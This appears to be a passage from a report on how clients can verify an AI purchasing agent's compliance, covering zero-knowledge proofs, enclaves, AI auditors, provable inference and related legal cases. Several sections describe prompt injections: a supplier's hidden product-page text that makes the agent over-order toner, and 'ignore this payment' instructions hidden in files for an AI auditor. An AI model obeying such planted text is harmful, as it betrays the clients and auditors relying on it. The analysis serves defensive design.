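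By March 2026 researchers were working on full machine-checked proofs. zkSecurity (2026) describes a project in which, after weeks of work, the only thing left to prove was that the large prime used with BN254 is prime. The computer couldn't confirm this by trying divisors, because the number is 254 bits long. It needed a certificate based on a theorem from 1876, which reduces the question to smaller primes that are proved prime in the same way.

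The purchasing agent's circuit is well suited to this kind of verification because it repeats a few small parts, such as a hash, a range check and a list check, thousands of times. Once someone has verified each part, the main remaining task is to show that the circuit connects them correctly.

AI systems now find serious flaws in cryptographic software. One of them, an auditor called zkao, found the OpenVM flaw. Chaliasos and Pham ran language models first with a simple prompt and then with expert-written instructions, and repeated the scans when newer models appeared. The auditor produced a detailed report and a small working demonstration, so the human experts could quickly see that it was worth sending to OpenVM's developers. They then confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw and worked out which projects it affected.

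*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes another experiment, which found seven confirmed flaws in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. One was a rounding error in a shared-signature scheme, and another completely broke the access controls of an encryption scheme.

Neither experiment examined a hand-written circuit like the purchasing agent's. However, the OpenVM flaw was an insufficient check on a value from the prover, the most common kind of circuit flaw. For the client, an AI review is an inexpensive addition to a human one, and worth repeating whenever a better model comes out. Dishonest operators can run the same models, so a flaw that an AI system can find is unlikely to stay secret for long.

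### What leaks outside the proof

A proof can also leak private data, for example if the random numbers used to make it are predictable. Only three of the 141 flaws in the survey broke the zero-knowledge property, but this may understate the risk, because many of the systems it covered use proofs to save computation and handle little private data. A leaky proof verifies normally, so the client has no reason to complain, and the operator can't take it back once it's sent. The operator is therefore responsible for having the software checked for leaks before sending the first proof.

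Even a perfect proof doesn't hide the circumstances in which the operator made it. Suppose payments above €2,000 need a manager's approval, and the agent proves it has that approval in a separate check. Each of these checks reveals that the agent is about to make a payment above €2,000. If the gateway refuses a request and two new ones follow within a minute, an observer may guess that the agent has split a purchase.

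The published roots leak information too. If each daily root comes with a signed number of entries, a competitor can see that the agent made 12 payments on Monday and 140 on Tuesday. The operator could instead publish a salted hash of the number and give the number only to the client.

For checks before payment, the operator could run one combined check for all the rules on a fixed schedule, with dummy requests when the agent has nothing to buy. Checking every 15 minutes would mean 2,976 checks in March for 1,000 real payments. The computation is trivial, but a payment would wait seven and a half minutes on average, and longer on busy days. Gopalakrishna mentions another untested option, private information retrieval, which fetches a record without revealing which one.

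The time or computation a proof takes can also depend on private data. A zkVM proof can reveal roughly how many steps the program took. For example, a program that searches the supplier list from the top and stops at the first match takes fewer steps if most payments go to suppliers near the top. The programmer can avoid this leak by making the program always search the whole list.

A client may take a missing proof as a sign that the agent broke a rule, but a refusal or delay can also have an innocent cause. Fourteen of the flaws in the survey caused systems to reject true statements or stop working. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in one month out of 50, and a technical fault delays the proof in one out of 50 of the other months. When a proof fails to arrive, the chance that the agent broke a rule is then only about one half.

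The contract can reduce this ambiguity by setting a delivery date, such as the tenth of the following month. The operator should send the proof on that date even if it is ready sooner, so that the timing doesn't reveal which months were difficult. The contract should also specify what happens if no proof arrives. Gopalakrishna leaves open whether a failed check should block an action or send it to a person for review. For the month-end proof, the client could allow a few days for repairs and then have an auditor who is bound to secrecy read the log.

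## When another kind of assurance does the job better

For some rules, another kind of assurance takes fewer resources than a proof and gives better evidence. A client that can have an auditor read the log whenever a proof fails to arrive may not need the proof. A bank can block forbidden payments before they happen, and an enclave can run the same check as the proof in far less time.

### Blocking the payment

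Suppose the purchasing agent can pay only with a company card that has limits of €5,000 per purchase and €400,000 per month. If the agent tries to spend €9,000, the card issuer declines the payment. The operator could still prove in April that no payment in March exceeded €5,000, but the client could learn the same thing from a letter from the issuer confirming the card's limits for that month.

Digital currencies have a similar tool called an allowance. The client keeps its money in its own wallet and permits the agent to withdraw up to €400,000. The contract that manages the currency rejects any withdrawal beyond that sum, and anyone can look up the allowance on the blockchain. A standard allowance caps only the total, so limiting each payment requires another contract.

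The issuer's letter should list every change to the limits during the month, because an operator that manages its own card could raise the cap to €10,000 on 12 March, let the agent spend €9,000, and restore the old cap the same day. The client can prevent this if the issuer agrees not to raise a limit without the client's consent.

A proof is more useful when the agent has several ways to pay. If it has a bank account, a card and a wallet, each with a limit of €400,000, it can spend €1.2 million. The client could split a €400,000 budget into limits of €250,000, €100,000 and €50,000, but then the agent might be unable to pay a €3,000 invoice by card while €60,000 sits unused in the bank account. With a single log for all three, the operator can instead prove that total spending stayed within €400,000. The client still needs outside evidence from all three providers that the log is complete.

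An insurer or trading partner may also need evidence that the bank won't give to outsiders, or that the operator can't share without revealing which bank it uses. An ordinary payment card can't enforce some rules, such as a spending limit over any 24-hour period or a requirement that a manager approve payments above €2,000.

### Paying only on signed facts

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, extends prevention to rules about facts that the payment system doesn't know. The model is the way institutions govern doctors, judges and financial officers. Nobody monitors how a doctor thinks, but prescribing a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. Similarly, the agent plans as it likes but can't carry out high-risk actions itself. Applied to a purchase, the procedure would look like this:

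1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it wants to pay supplier 57 €4,000. The hub issues a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent services. The supplier register might confirm that supplier 57 is approved, the warehouse that the goods have arrived, and the budget system that enough money is left. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time.
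3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed policy to the facts. It refuses the payment unless the policy permits it.
4. The hub makes the payment or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The agent can't forge a delivery note because it lacks the warehouse's key, and it can't reuse an old one because the identifier wouldn't match. The hub also signs a receipt for each completed action, and that receipt can serve as evidence for the next action. In the paper's medical example, a doctor's software can't prescribe a controlled drug to a transferred patient until there is a receipt showing that the patient's earlier records were released.

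Suppose €6,000 is left in the month's budget and the agent requests two payments of €4,000 at the same moment. The budget system truthfully confirms both times that €6,000 is available, the hub permits both payments, and together they exceed the budget by €2,000. Having each confirmation expire after a few minutes doesn't prevent this. The budget system would have to reserve the money for each payment when it signs the confirmation.

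Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can check who signed a fact but not whether it is true, and that an agent can split a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted. Gathering several statements for every action also takes time, so the method suits a few large payments better than 1,000 small ones. There is a working proof of concept, but the paper gives no timings.

Anyone allowed to read the hub's log can recheck the signatures and reapply the policy, but they also see the facts it contains. If the operator has to keep those facts from an insurer, it still needs a zero-knowledge proof. The two methods can also work together, because the hub can accept a proof that a calculation on private data was correct and use only the result.

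### An auditor who keeps the log confidential

An auditor who receives the log can check all three purchasing rules with a spreadsheet in a few minutes. More importantly, the auditor can ask questions that nobody planned, such as why the agent paid the same supplier €4,500 on Monday and again on Tuesday, why toner cost twice as much in the last week of March, or whether the supplier's new bank account belongs to the supplier. The auditor can then request invoices, phone the supplier and compare the log with the bank statement. A circuit checks only the conditions written into it, so it would accept a purchase split into two payments.

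The operator still has to show one outsider, the auditor, every supplier and price. The international code of ethics for accountants makes confidentiality one of its five fundamental principles, and the operator can add penalties in a contract. But an auditor can make mistakes, and one who also works for a competitor can't forget what the operator pays. The client receives a conclusion it can't check, so it should have a say in who does the audit and what the auditor examines. An operator that chooses both could steer the audit away from problems.

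The cheaper option depends mainly on how many people need an answer and how often. An audit that takes one day a month at €1,000 a day costs €12,000 a year. Computing the proofs costs at most a few dozen euros a year, but someone first has to write and review the program. The auditor may well be cheaper in the first year if there is only one client, but if 50 clients each want their own auditor, the proof is far cheaper because all 50 can check the same file.

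The client can also use both, with a monthly proof and an audit once a year or after something unusual. The proof then covers the routine question, which leaves the auditor time for other questions.

### Opening a random sample

The operator could instead open a random sample of entries and show that each one matches the published root. This needs only hashes, but it can miss violations. If 10 entries in a log of 10,000 break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing any given violation and about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of missing all ten.

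| Entries opened, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding one of 10 violations | Chance of finding a single violation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 30% |

If ten of a log's 10,000 entries break the rule, a client who checks entries at random has to see nearly a third of the log to be 97% sure of finding at least one violation. A zero-knowledge proof covers every entry without revealing any of them.

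The client should choose the entries at random after the operator has published the root. If a hash of the root determined the selection instead, as in Fiat–Shamir, the operator could keep changing a salt and recomputing the root until the selection missed all ten violations. Each attempt would have a 74% chance of success, so the operator would rarely need more than two or three.

Spot checks work much better against widespread cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses them to show that an AI provider ran the model it advertised. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks find an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half of the computation wrong, 105 checks have about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of missing every error, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give a cheater almost no chance of success. With a tenth wrong, the same level of security takes 691 checks. With only a thousandth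 wrong, as in the log above, it takes about 73,000 checks, seven times the number of entries.

Sampling is also a poor way to check a total. Suppose the purchasing agent spent €402,000 in 1,000 payments, which is €2,000 over its limit, and individual payments typically differ from the average by about €1,000. An estimate of the total from 100 opened entries would have a standard error of about €95,000, far too large to detect the excess.

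An auditor can compare an opened entry with the invoice and the bank's record, which a proof can't do. If 5% of the month's 1,000 entries are false, comparing 30 random entries with bank records has about a 79% chance of revealing at least one false entry. So checking a small sample is a useful addition to a proof, especially if only an auditor sees the opened entries.

### Running the check in an enclave

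An ordinary program can check the purchasing log in milliseconds, and it runs at nearly the same speed in an enclave. Proving the same check with a zkVM can take an hour. The difference hardly matters for one report a month, but it matters more for a million payments, or when a long check has to finish before each payment. With an enclave, the programmer also doesn't have to learn about constraints or worry about numbers wrapping around.

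In exchange, the client has to trust the hardware. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's enclave technology, this means trusting that AMD has not put a backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and issues genuine certificates, and that the firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaws. The program in the enclave can also have errors, so the client should review it as it would a circuit.

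Researchers published several attacks on enclaves in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An attacker who watches the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Preventing these attacks requires changes to the processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also cites WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves on servers through the memory connection, and Heracles, an attack on AMD's enclaves.

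*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies a machine's attestations on Intel's newer TDX enclaves. The paper also presents an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips that needs no extra hardware. The attack software takes over the chip's security processor through a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, then reads the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because the keys depend only on the seed and the firmware version, anyone with the seed can derive the key for the latest version and sign attestations that claim the firmware is fully updated.

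These attacks matter especially for the purchasing agent because the operator under suspicion may own the machine. An operator with a server in its own office can open the case, extract the key and sign a false attestation that March's log obeyed every rule. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded places, such as cloud providers' data centres, resist physical attacks better. The client should therefore insist on a data centre that the operator doesn't control and refuse chips whose keys attackers can extract. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the enclave is, so the client also needs evidence of its location. *TEE Anchor* and *Proof of Cloud* both propose ways to provide this evidence.

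An attack on an enclave can harm the operator too. If an employee of the data centre breaks into the enclave while it checks the log, they can read every supplier and price. An operator that makes a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer avoids this risk.

### Proving a language model's verdict

Methods that depend on fixed rules cannot enforce "only reasonable purchases". The operator could instead prove that an agreed AI model approved each purchase, as in NiyamAI, but until recently such proofs were too slow for large language models. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026.

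Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another system and compares both with zkLLM, which researchers published in 2024:

| System | Size of the model | What it proved | Time on one graphics processor | Zero-knowledge |
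|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 13 min 23 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 3 min 43 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 1 min 33 s | No |

The graphics processors differ, so these times reflect the hardware as well as the methods. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 for FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the first token after the prompt. That is enough for a "yes" or "no" verdict if the model answers immediately, but a model that reasons first writes many more tokens.

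If each purchase fits into a prompt of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove 1,000 verdicts in 42 batches, which would take about 2.6 hours. This would cost roughly €10, at a few euros an hour for the processor. The size of the proofs is a bigger problem, because the client would receive almost 19 GB a month at 18.8 MB per proof.

Privacy is a harder problem. Both systems are meant for a customer who knows the prompt and wants to know which model answered it. In the purchasing case, the model could be public, but the prompt describes a private purchase. The operator would need a version that hides the prompt and connects it to the log's root. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they would suit an auditor who is allowed to read the log anyway. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB long and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

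Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round results differently depending on the hardware and software. The replacement sometimes answers differently from the original. Solberg reports that Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, although its scores on two standard benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points. The parties can avoid disputes over these differences by naming the whole-number version in their contract as the judge.

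Proving only random parts of the computation reduces the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that opens random entries of a committed record of the computation. Song's system also relies on samples, but its default settings let a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens without detection. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's long reply, where the main worry is a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but changing a single token in a purchasing verdict turns "no" into "yes".

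Even a complete proof doesn't rule out manipulation of the model. The supplier could have written "routine order, already approved" on the invoice to influence the model. The operator could also describe a dubious purchase in ten ways and submit the description that gets a "yes". To prevent this, the contract should fix the wording of the question and which documents go into the prompt. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the operator could also repeat the question until the model gives the desired answer. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies.

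### An AI auditor inside an enclave

In April 2026, Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposed putting an AI auditor in an enclave, where it can read private documents and answer questions about them. The design has three AI agents. One works for the client and asks questions, one works for the owner of the data and supplies documents, and the third is the auditor. A session runs in five steps:

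1. The owner's agent sets limits, for example 40 questions per session and 50 document requests per question. The enclave attests which auditor program is running.
2. The owner's agent hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes, so the owner can't change a file during the audit.
3. The client's agent breaks a broad question into simple ones, and the auditor reads or searches the files to answer each of them.
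4. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks anything else.
5. Both the auditor and the owner's agent sign a hash chain of everything they exchanged. The client receives a signed certificate for each answer, and an encrypted report explains the auditor's reasoning.

For the purchasing agent, the client could ask questions that nobody has to turn into equations, such as whether any purchase looks like an attempt to split an order or whether the agent paid well above an earlier quote.

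Rowstron tested the design on the published software of 21 computer science papers. The client's agent asked five broad questions about each, such as whether the software implements what the paper describes and whether it seems complete and tested. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. In an earlier test on the project's own software, the auditor found that the software lacked the limit on questions described in a draft of the project's paper.

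When Rowstron gave the client's agent the wrong paper for each program, the agent correctly answered "no" to all 42 questions about whether the paper and the software matched. The other three questions about each program concerned only the software, so the wrong paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20%, which is true only if the 42 questions about the paper are counted too. If verdicts on purchases varied as much, two audits of the same 1,000 purchases would disagree on nearly 300 of them.

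As a further check, a coding tool with full access to the software reviewed all 105 answers from the first experiment and disagreed with 11. These disagreements don't give an error rate, because the tool used a model from the same family, saw the original verdicts and could be wrong itself. But one of them shows a clear weakness in the auditor, which keeps no memory between questions. The tool found that one program consisted of empty files. The auditor had already concluded that this program didn't implement its paper, but then rated it complete and of prototype quality.

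The experiments didn't test the privacy protection. Rowstron emulated the enclave because the computer didn't have one, and the language model ran on Google's servers, where Google could in principle read the documents. A smaller model could run inside an enclave but would probably make more mistakes. Rowstron expects providers to offer their best models in enclaves soon.

The limit of 40 questions doesn't protect small secrets either. Each answer has four possible values, or two bits, so a session reveals at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a program but enough to find the purchasing agent's monthly total by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in. The operator should approve the questions in advance, an extension that Rowstron suggests.

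A dishonest operator could also hide instructions to the auditor in the files, such as "ignore this payment". The design doesn't prevent this attack, but it does preserve evidence against the operator, who has to add the text before the audit and sign the record. However, only the operator can decrypt the detailed report, so the client would have to suspect something, and would probably need a legal right to see the report, before it could use that evidence.

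For now, an AI auditor is best suited to flagging purchases for a person to review. It can read every invoice, which a human auditor rarely has time to do, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. If a client wants a final decision on whether a purchase was reasonable, a person should make it.

### Logs that the law requires

A proof can't replace the log when a law requires the log itself. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and those that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 21, an authority can obtain the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request. The authority must protect any trade secrets in them, so the provider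 has less reason to offer a proof instead.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An agent that only buys supplies for a firm probably isn't high-risk, but tax and accounting laws still require the firm to keep its invoices and payment records for years.

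Gopalakrishna points out that the AI Act requires the ability to keep logs but not cryptographic protection against tampering, so an operator that publishes Merkle roots does more than the Act requires. A proof can still be a useful addition for people who have no right to see the log.

In other areas, EU law favours proofs over data. Gopalakrishna cites the 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets, which names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a fact about someone without revealing the data behind it. For example, a shop could learn that a customer is over 18 without seeing the customer's date of birth. An operator should check which kind of law applies before deleting a log and keeping only the proof.

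### Choosing by what the client needs

| What the client needs | Best choice | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed cap on one card or account | A card limit or an allowance | The issuer or the contract, and that nobody raised the limit |
| Payment only after delivery or another outside event | Signed facts before each payment | The services that sign, and whoever runs the hub |
| A limit across several payment systems, with private details | A zero-knowledge proof | That the log is complete and true |
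| The same private answer every month for many outsiders | A zero-knowledge proof | That the log is complete and true |
| A fast private check of a very large log | An enclave in a data centre outside the operator's control | The chip maker, the data centre and the source of the log |
| Evidence that entries match real payments | A random sample compared with bank records | The bank, and whoever compares the records |
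| Answers to questions that nobody planned | An auditor under a duty of confidence | The auditor's competence and discretion |
| A judgement on whether purchases were reasonable | A human auditor, with an AI auditor to find doubtful cases | The auditor's judgement |
| Compliance with a law that requires records | The log itself, with published roots | That the operator recorded events truthfully |

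## Which disputes a proof can settle

Suppose the client has verified the operator's proof for March, and six complaints about that month then arrive. In five of them, both sides could accept the proof and still disagree.

### Six complaints about March

**An over-limit payment.** The client alleges that the agent paid €9,000 for a machine in a single payment. If the published root commits to the true amount of every payment, the proof refutes the allegation without anyone having to read the log.

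How much the proof should reassure the client depends on how easily the operator could have left an over-limit payment out of the log. If the client initially puts the chance of such a payment at 10%, the operator could hide it in one case out of five, and an operator whose agent stayed within the limit always delivers a valid proof, then receiving a valid proof lowers the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If the operator could always hide the payment, the chance stays at 10%. The probability that someone forged the proof is normally far too small to affect either figure.

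Even a proven breach wouldn't settle what the operator owes. If the machine was worth €9,000 and the client wanted it, the client may have lost nothing.

A supplier says the operator never paid its €3,200 invoice. The proof can't settle this dispute, because a month with no payments would also obey the three rules. The operator can instead open the log entry for that payment. The supplier already knows its account number and the amount, so the operator reveals nothing private by opening the entry.

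The opened entry shows that the operator recorded a payment before the dispute began, but only bank records show whether the money arrived. The two sides might also agree that €3,200 arrived and disagree about which of two invoices it was for.

**Unsuitable goods.** The client says that 40 office chairs are too flimsy for a call centre. The log holds only payees, amounts and times, so it has no information about the chairs' quality. A fuller log might help if it included a message in which the agent mentioned the call centre, because many legal systems hold a seller responsible if the goods don't suit a purpose that the buyer made known. But the operator would have to show that message, and someone would still have to look at the chairs.

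An approved supplier hid text on a product page that told the agent to order a year's worth of toner, and the agent paid €4,800. The payment obeys all three rules, so the operator can produce the same proof whether or not the agent was manipulated.

To investigate the claim, someone needs to know what the agent read. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes a ledger that stores hashes of each agent's inputs and outputs, which lets an investigator find the step at which planted content entered. The paper also cites tests in which planted content corrupted the agent's output in every undefended trial. Those results make it hard for an operator to call such an attack unforeseeable. Finding the planted content establishes only the cause, and who bears the loss depends on fault, for example whether the operator took reasonable precautions or the client insisted on using that shop.

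Suppose the contract approves a supplier called Hartmann, and whoever maintains the supplier list adds the account of a Hartmann subsidiary. The agent pays the subsidiary €31,000 over the month. The proof can show that the account is on the list, but not that it belongs there, which depends on what the parties meant by "Hartmann". Because of this specification gap, the operator also couldn't prove compliance if the account were missing from the list, even if the contract allowed the payments.

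A proof can still narrow this dispute. The operator could prove that the subsidiary received €31,000 in total and that every other payee was on the undisputed part of the list. An arbitrator would then have one word to interpret and would know how much money depends on it.

A proof can't settle whether the client agreed to the spending limit. The client may say it agreed to a cap of €3,000, or that the employee who accepted €5,000 had no authority to do so. The circuit takes 500,000 cents as a public input and works the same way whoever chose that number. A signed contract would settle which cap the employee accepted. Whether the employee could bind the client depends on the client's internal rules and on what the operator could reasonably believe. In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) similarly distinguishes, for AI agents in general, between showing that a record is authentic and showing under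 whose authority the agent acted.

Only the complaint about the €9,000 payment depends on whether a computation over the log returns "true". Adding more rules to the circuit would help with some future disputes, such as one about a late approval, but it wouldn't add information about chairs, intentions or the meaning of a name to the log.

### The airline that lost despite a correct link

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt money because of what the airline's chatbot had written. Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to its policy page, Air Canada didn't grant the reduction after the journey, and it refused to refund the difference.

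Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal relied on |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | A screenshot of the reply and the airline's own policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate |
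| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt's account, which was consistent with their actions |
| This caused a loss | The difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares |

A log could have helped establish only what the chatbot wrote, and nobody disputed that. An Air Canada representative had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.

Suppose Air Canada had required every chatbot reply about special fares to link to the official policy, and had proved in zero knowledge that the chatbot's entire log obeyed this rule. The proof would have been valid, because the reply to Moffatt did contain the link. But Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and it lost because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. A proof that the chatbot obeyed the linking rule would therefore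 not have shown that Air Canada had met its legal duty.

Two of Air Canada's other arguments failed for reasons that matter to an agent's operator. The airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so the airline wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, but it described the terms without supplying them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. An operator would make much the same mistake if it gave a judge a commitment to a spending policy without the contract the policy came from.

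The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives information differs from an agent that spends money. But the elements in the table are familiar, and a client who sues over a purchasing agent would often have to establish similar ones.

### Amazon and the meaning of "access"

Amazon's litigation over shopping agents involves far more money, but its central question has also been impossible to answer from a log. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the shop. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agent out, then sued in November 2025. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking.

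On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Amazon had to show that Perplexity "accessed" its computers. Perplexity argued that none of its own machines had entered Amazon's system, and compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should answer for what the assistant does.

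The judges found little case law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. They reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and that the assistant is a tool. On the facts before them, the user had accessed Amazon through it. The two companies described the data flow in much the same way, so a perfect cryptographic proof of it would have added nothing.

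The one fact the parties disputed, which the court left open, was whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself after Amazon detected and blocked it. A log could show that the identification changed and when, but a log alone couldn't show that someone changed it to get past the block.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. But the ruling depends on its particular facts, doesn't finally decide the case and leaves contract and tort claims open, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

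Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it wrote that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

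A proof could come closer to addressing the accusation about Perplexity's servers. A company that had published daily commitments to its network logs could later prove that the logs contained no connection of a certain kind. Its opponent would answer that the company writes those logs itself, and a court would probably want both sides' records.

The dispute over Muse points to a risk for the purchasing agent. A shop can exclude the agent even if the operator proves that every payment obeyed the client's rules, because the shop has its own rules and never agreed to the client's.

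### What card schemes and signed mandates cover

Card networks already have procedures for many of these complaints. Visa, for example, sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. The last group includes goods that never arrived or don't match their description. The banks on each side exchange documents such as receipts and delivery records within fixed time limits. A proof that the buyer's agent kept its spending below €400,000 for the month doesn't help a merchant accused of sending flimsy chairs.

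Such a proof might matter more when a cardholder says that they never authorised a purchase, but a signed instruction is simpler evidence. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and designed it around signed instructions called mandates. In the original version, an intent mandate covers purchases made while the user is away and records what the user asked the agent to buy and within what limits. A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

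If the client had signed an intent mandate with a €5,000 cap, it could hardly claim later that it had agreed to a €3,000 cap. The mandate would show where the cap came from, and the zero-knowledge proof would show that the log obeyed it. Neither would show whether the signer had the power to commit the client or had been tricked into signing.

Similarly, under Article 72 of the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a provider's record that someone used a payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. Businesses can agree on different terms with their bank, so a firm that gives an agent access to its account should check those terms.

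### The case for proofs in law

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for using zero-knowledge proofs in law. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent these proofs, is a coauthor. The paper argues that people who need to verify a fact often have to choose between revealing far too much and proving nothing.

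One example is a 2018 complaint by TargetSmart, an American political data firm. An investment firm had expressed interest in funding a partnership, and TargetSmart showed it program code, client information and contracts. According to the complaint, the investment firm represented TargetSmart's main competitor and leaked the material to it. The investment firm had signed a confidentiality agreement, but such an agreement can't undo a leak. It only lets the victim seek damages, which are hard to prove.

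Going to court can repeat the problem, because a company that sues over a stolen secret may have to show the secret to the opponent. Bamberger and colleagues describe how a company could instead prove that a rival took its customer list:

1. The plaintiff commits to its own list.
2. The defendant reveals its list to the plaintiff.
3. The plaintiff proves that the two lists have a certain number of records in common.

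The plaintiff can instead show its list while the defendant keeps its own hidden. Or the two sides can compute the proof jointly and reveal only the overlap. For computer programs or lists with notes, an expert would first define what counts as "similar" without seeing either side's material. The expert then learns no secrets and can still work on other cases.

Companies sometimes plant fake entries in their databases to detect copying. A plaintiff who reveals a fake entry in court can't use it again. The method could also help here, because a plaintiff could prove in zero knowledge that the entry appears in the defendant's database and keep it secret for reuse.

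The purchasing agent's operator could use the same procedure if it suspected a former employee of taking its list of 200 suppliers to a rival. Proving that 150 of them appear in the rival's records would support the suspicion but wouldn't establish theft, because two firms in the same trade might honestly share that many suppliers. The customer-list example avoids this difficulty by assuming that theft was the only way to obtain the names, so only the overlap is in question. In most real cases, establishing that assumption would be the hard part. Bamberger and colleagues accept this limit, writing that proofs can help the parties analyse evidence but can't determine the legal status of a claim.

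They also see an advantage in having to write the question down precisely. New York City's medical examiner used a forensic program that a regulator had approved without defining which changes would make it a different program. Employees apparently decided for themselves which changes needed new approval. If the office had had to prove that it was running the approved version, the regulator would have had to define this in advance. The client and the operator get the same benefit when they decide before March begins whether "Hartmann" includes its subsidiaries.

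*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies commitments and proofs to government decisions made by computers, such as choosing whom to audit for tax or whether to grant a visa. It argues that the tools courts and legislators now have were built to oversee people and often fail with computers. An authority could publish a commitment to its policy beforehand and then prove that each decision followed it. The public could confirm that officials had applied one fixed policy, even if the policy stayed secret.

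This property, procedural regularity, would also be useful to private parties. An operator with 50 clients could prove that it screened all their payments with the same secret fraud rule. The rule could still be a bad one, and all 50 clients would then be subject to the same mistakes.

The announcement of a talk at Aarhus University, based partly on the article by Bamberger and colleagues, goes further by contrasting current legal doctrine, which balances harms because it assumes that not all rights can be honoured, with cryptography that would honour all of them. Cryptography can honour a right to learn the answer to a defined question without giving up secrecy, but a right to look for questions that nobody has defined yet is harder to reconcile with secrecy.

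### Admitting, explaining and challenging a proof

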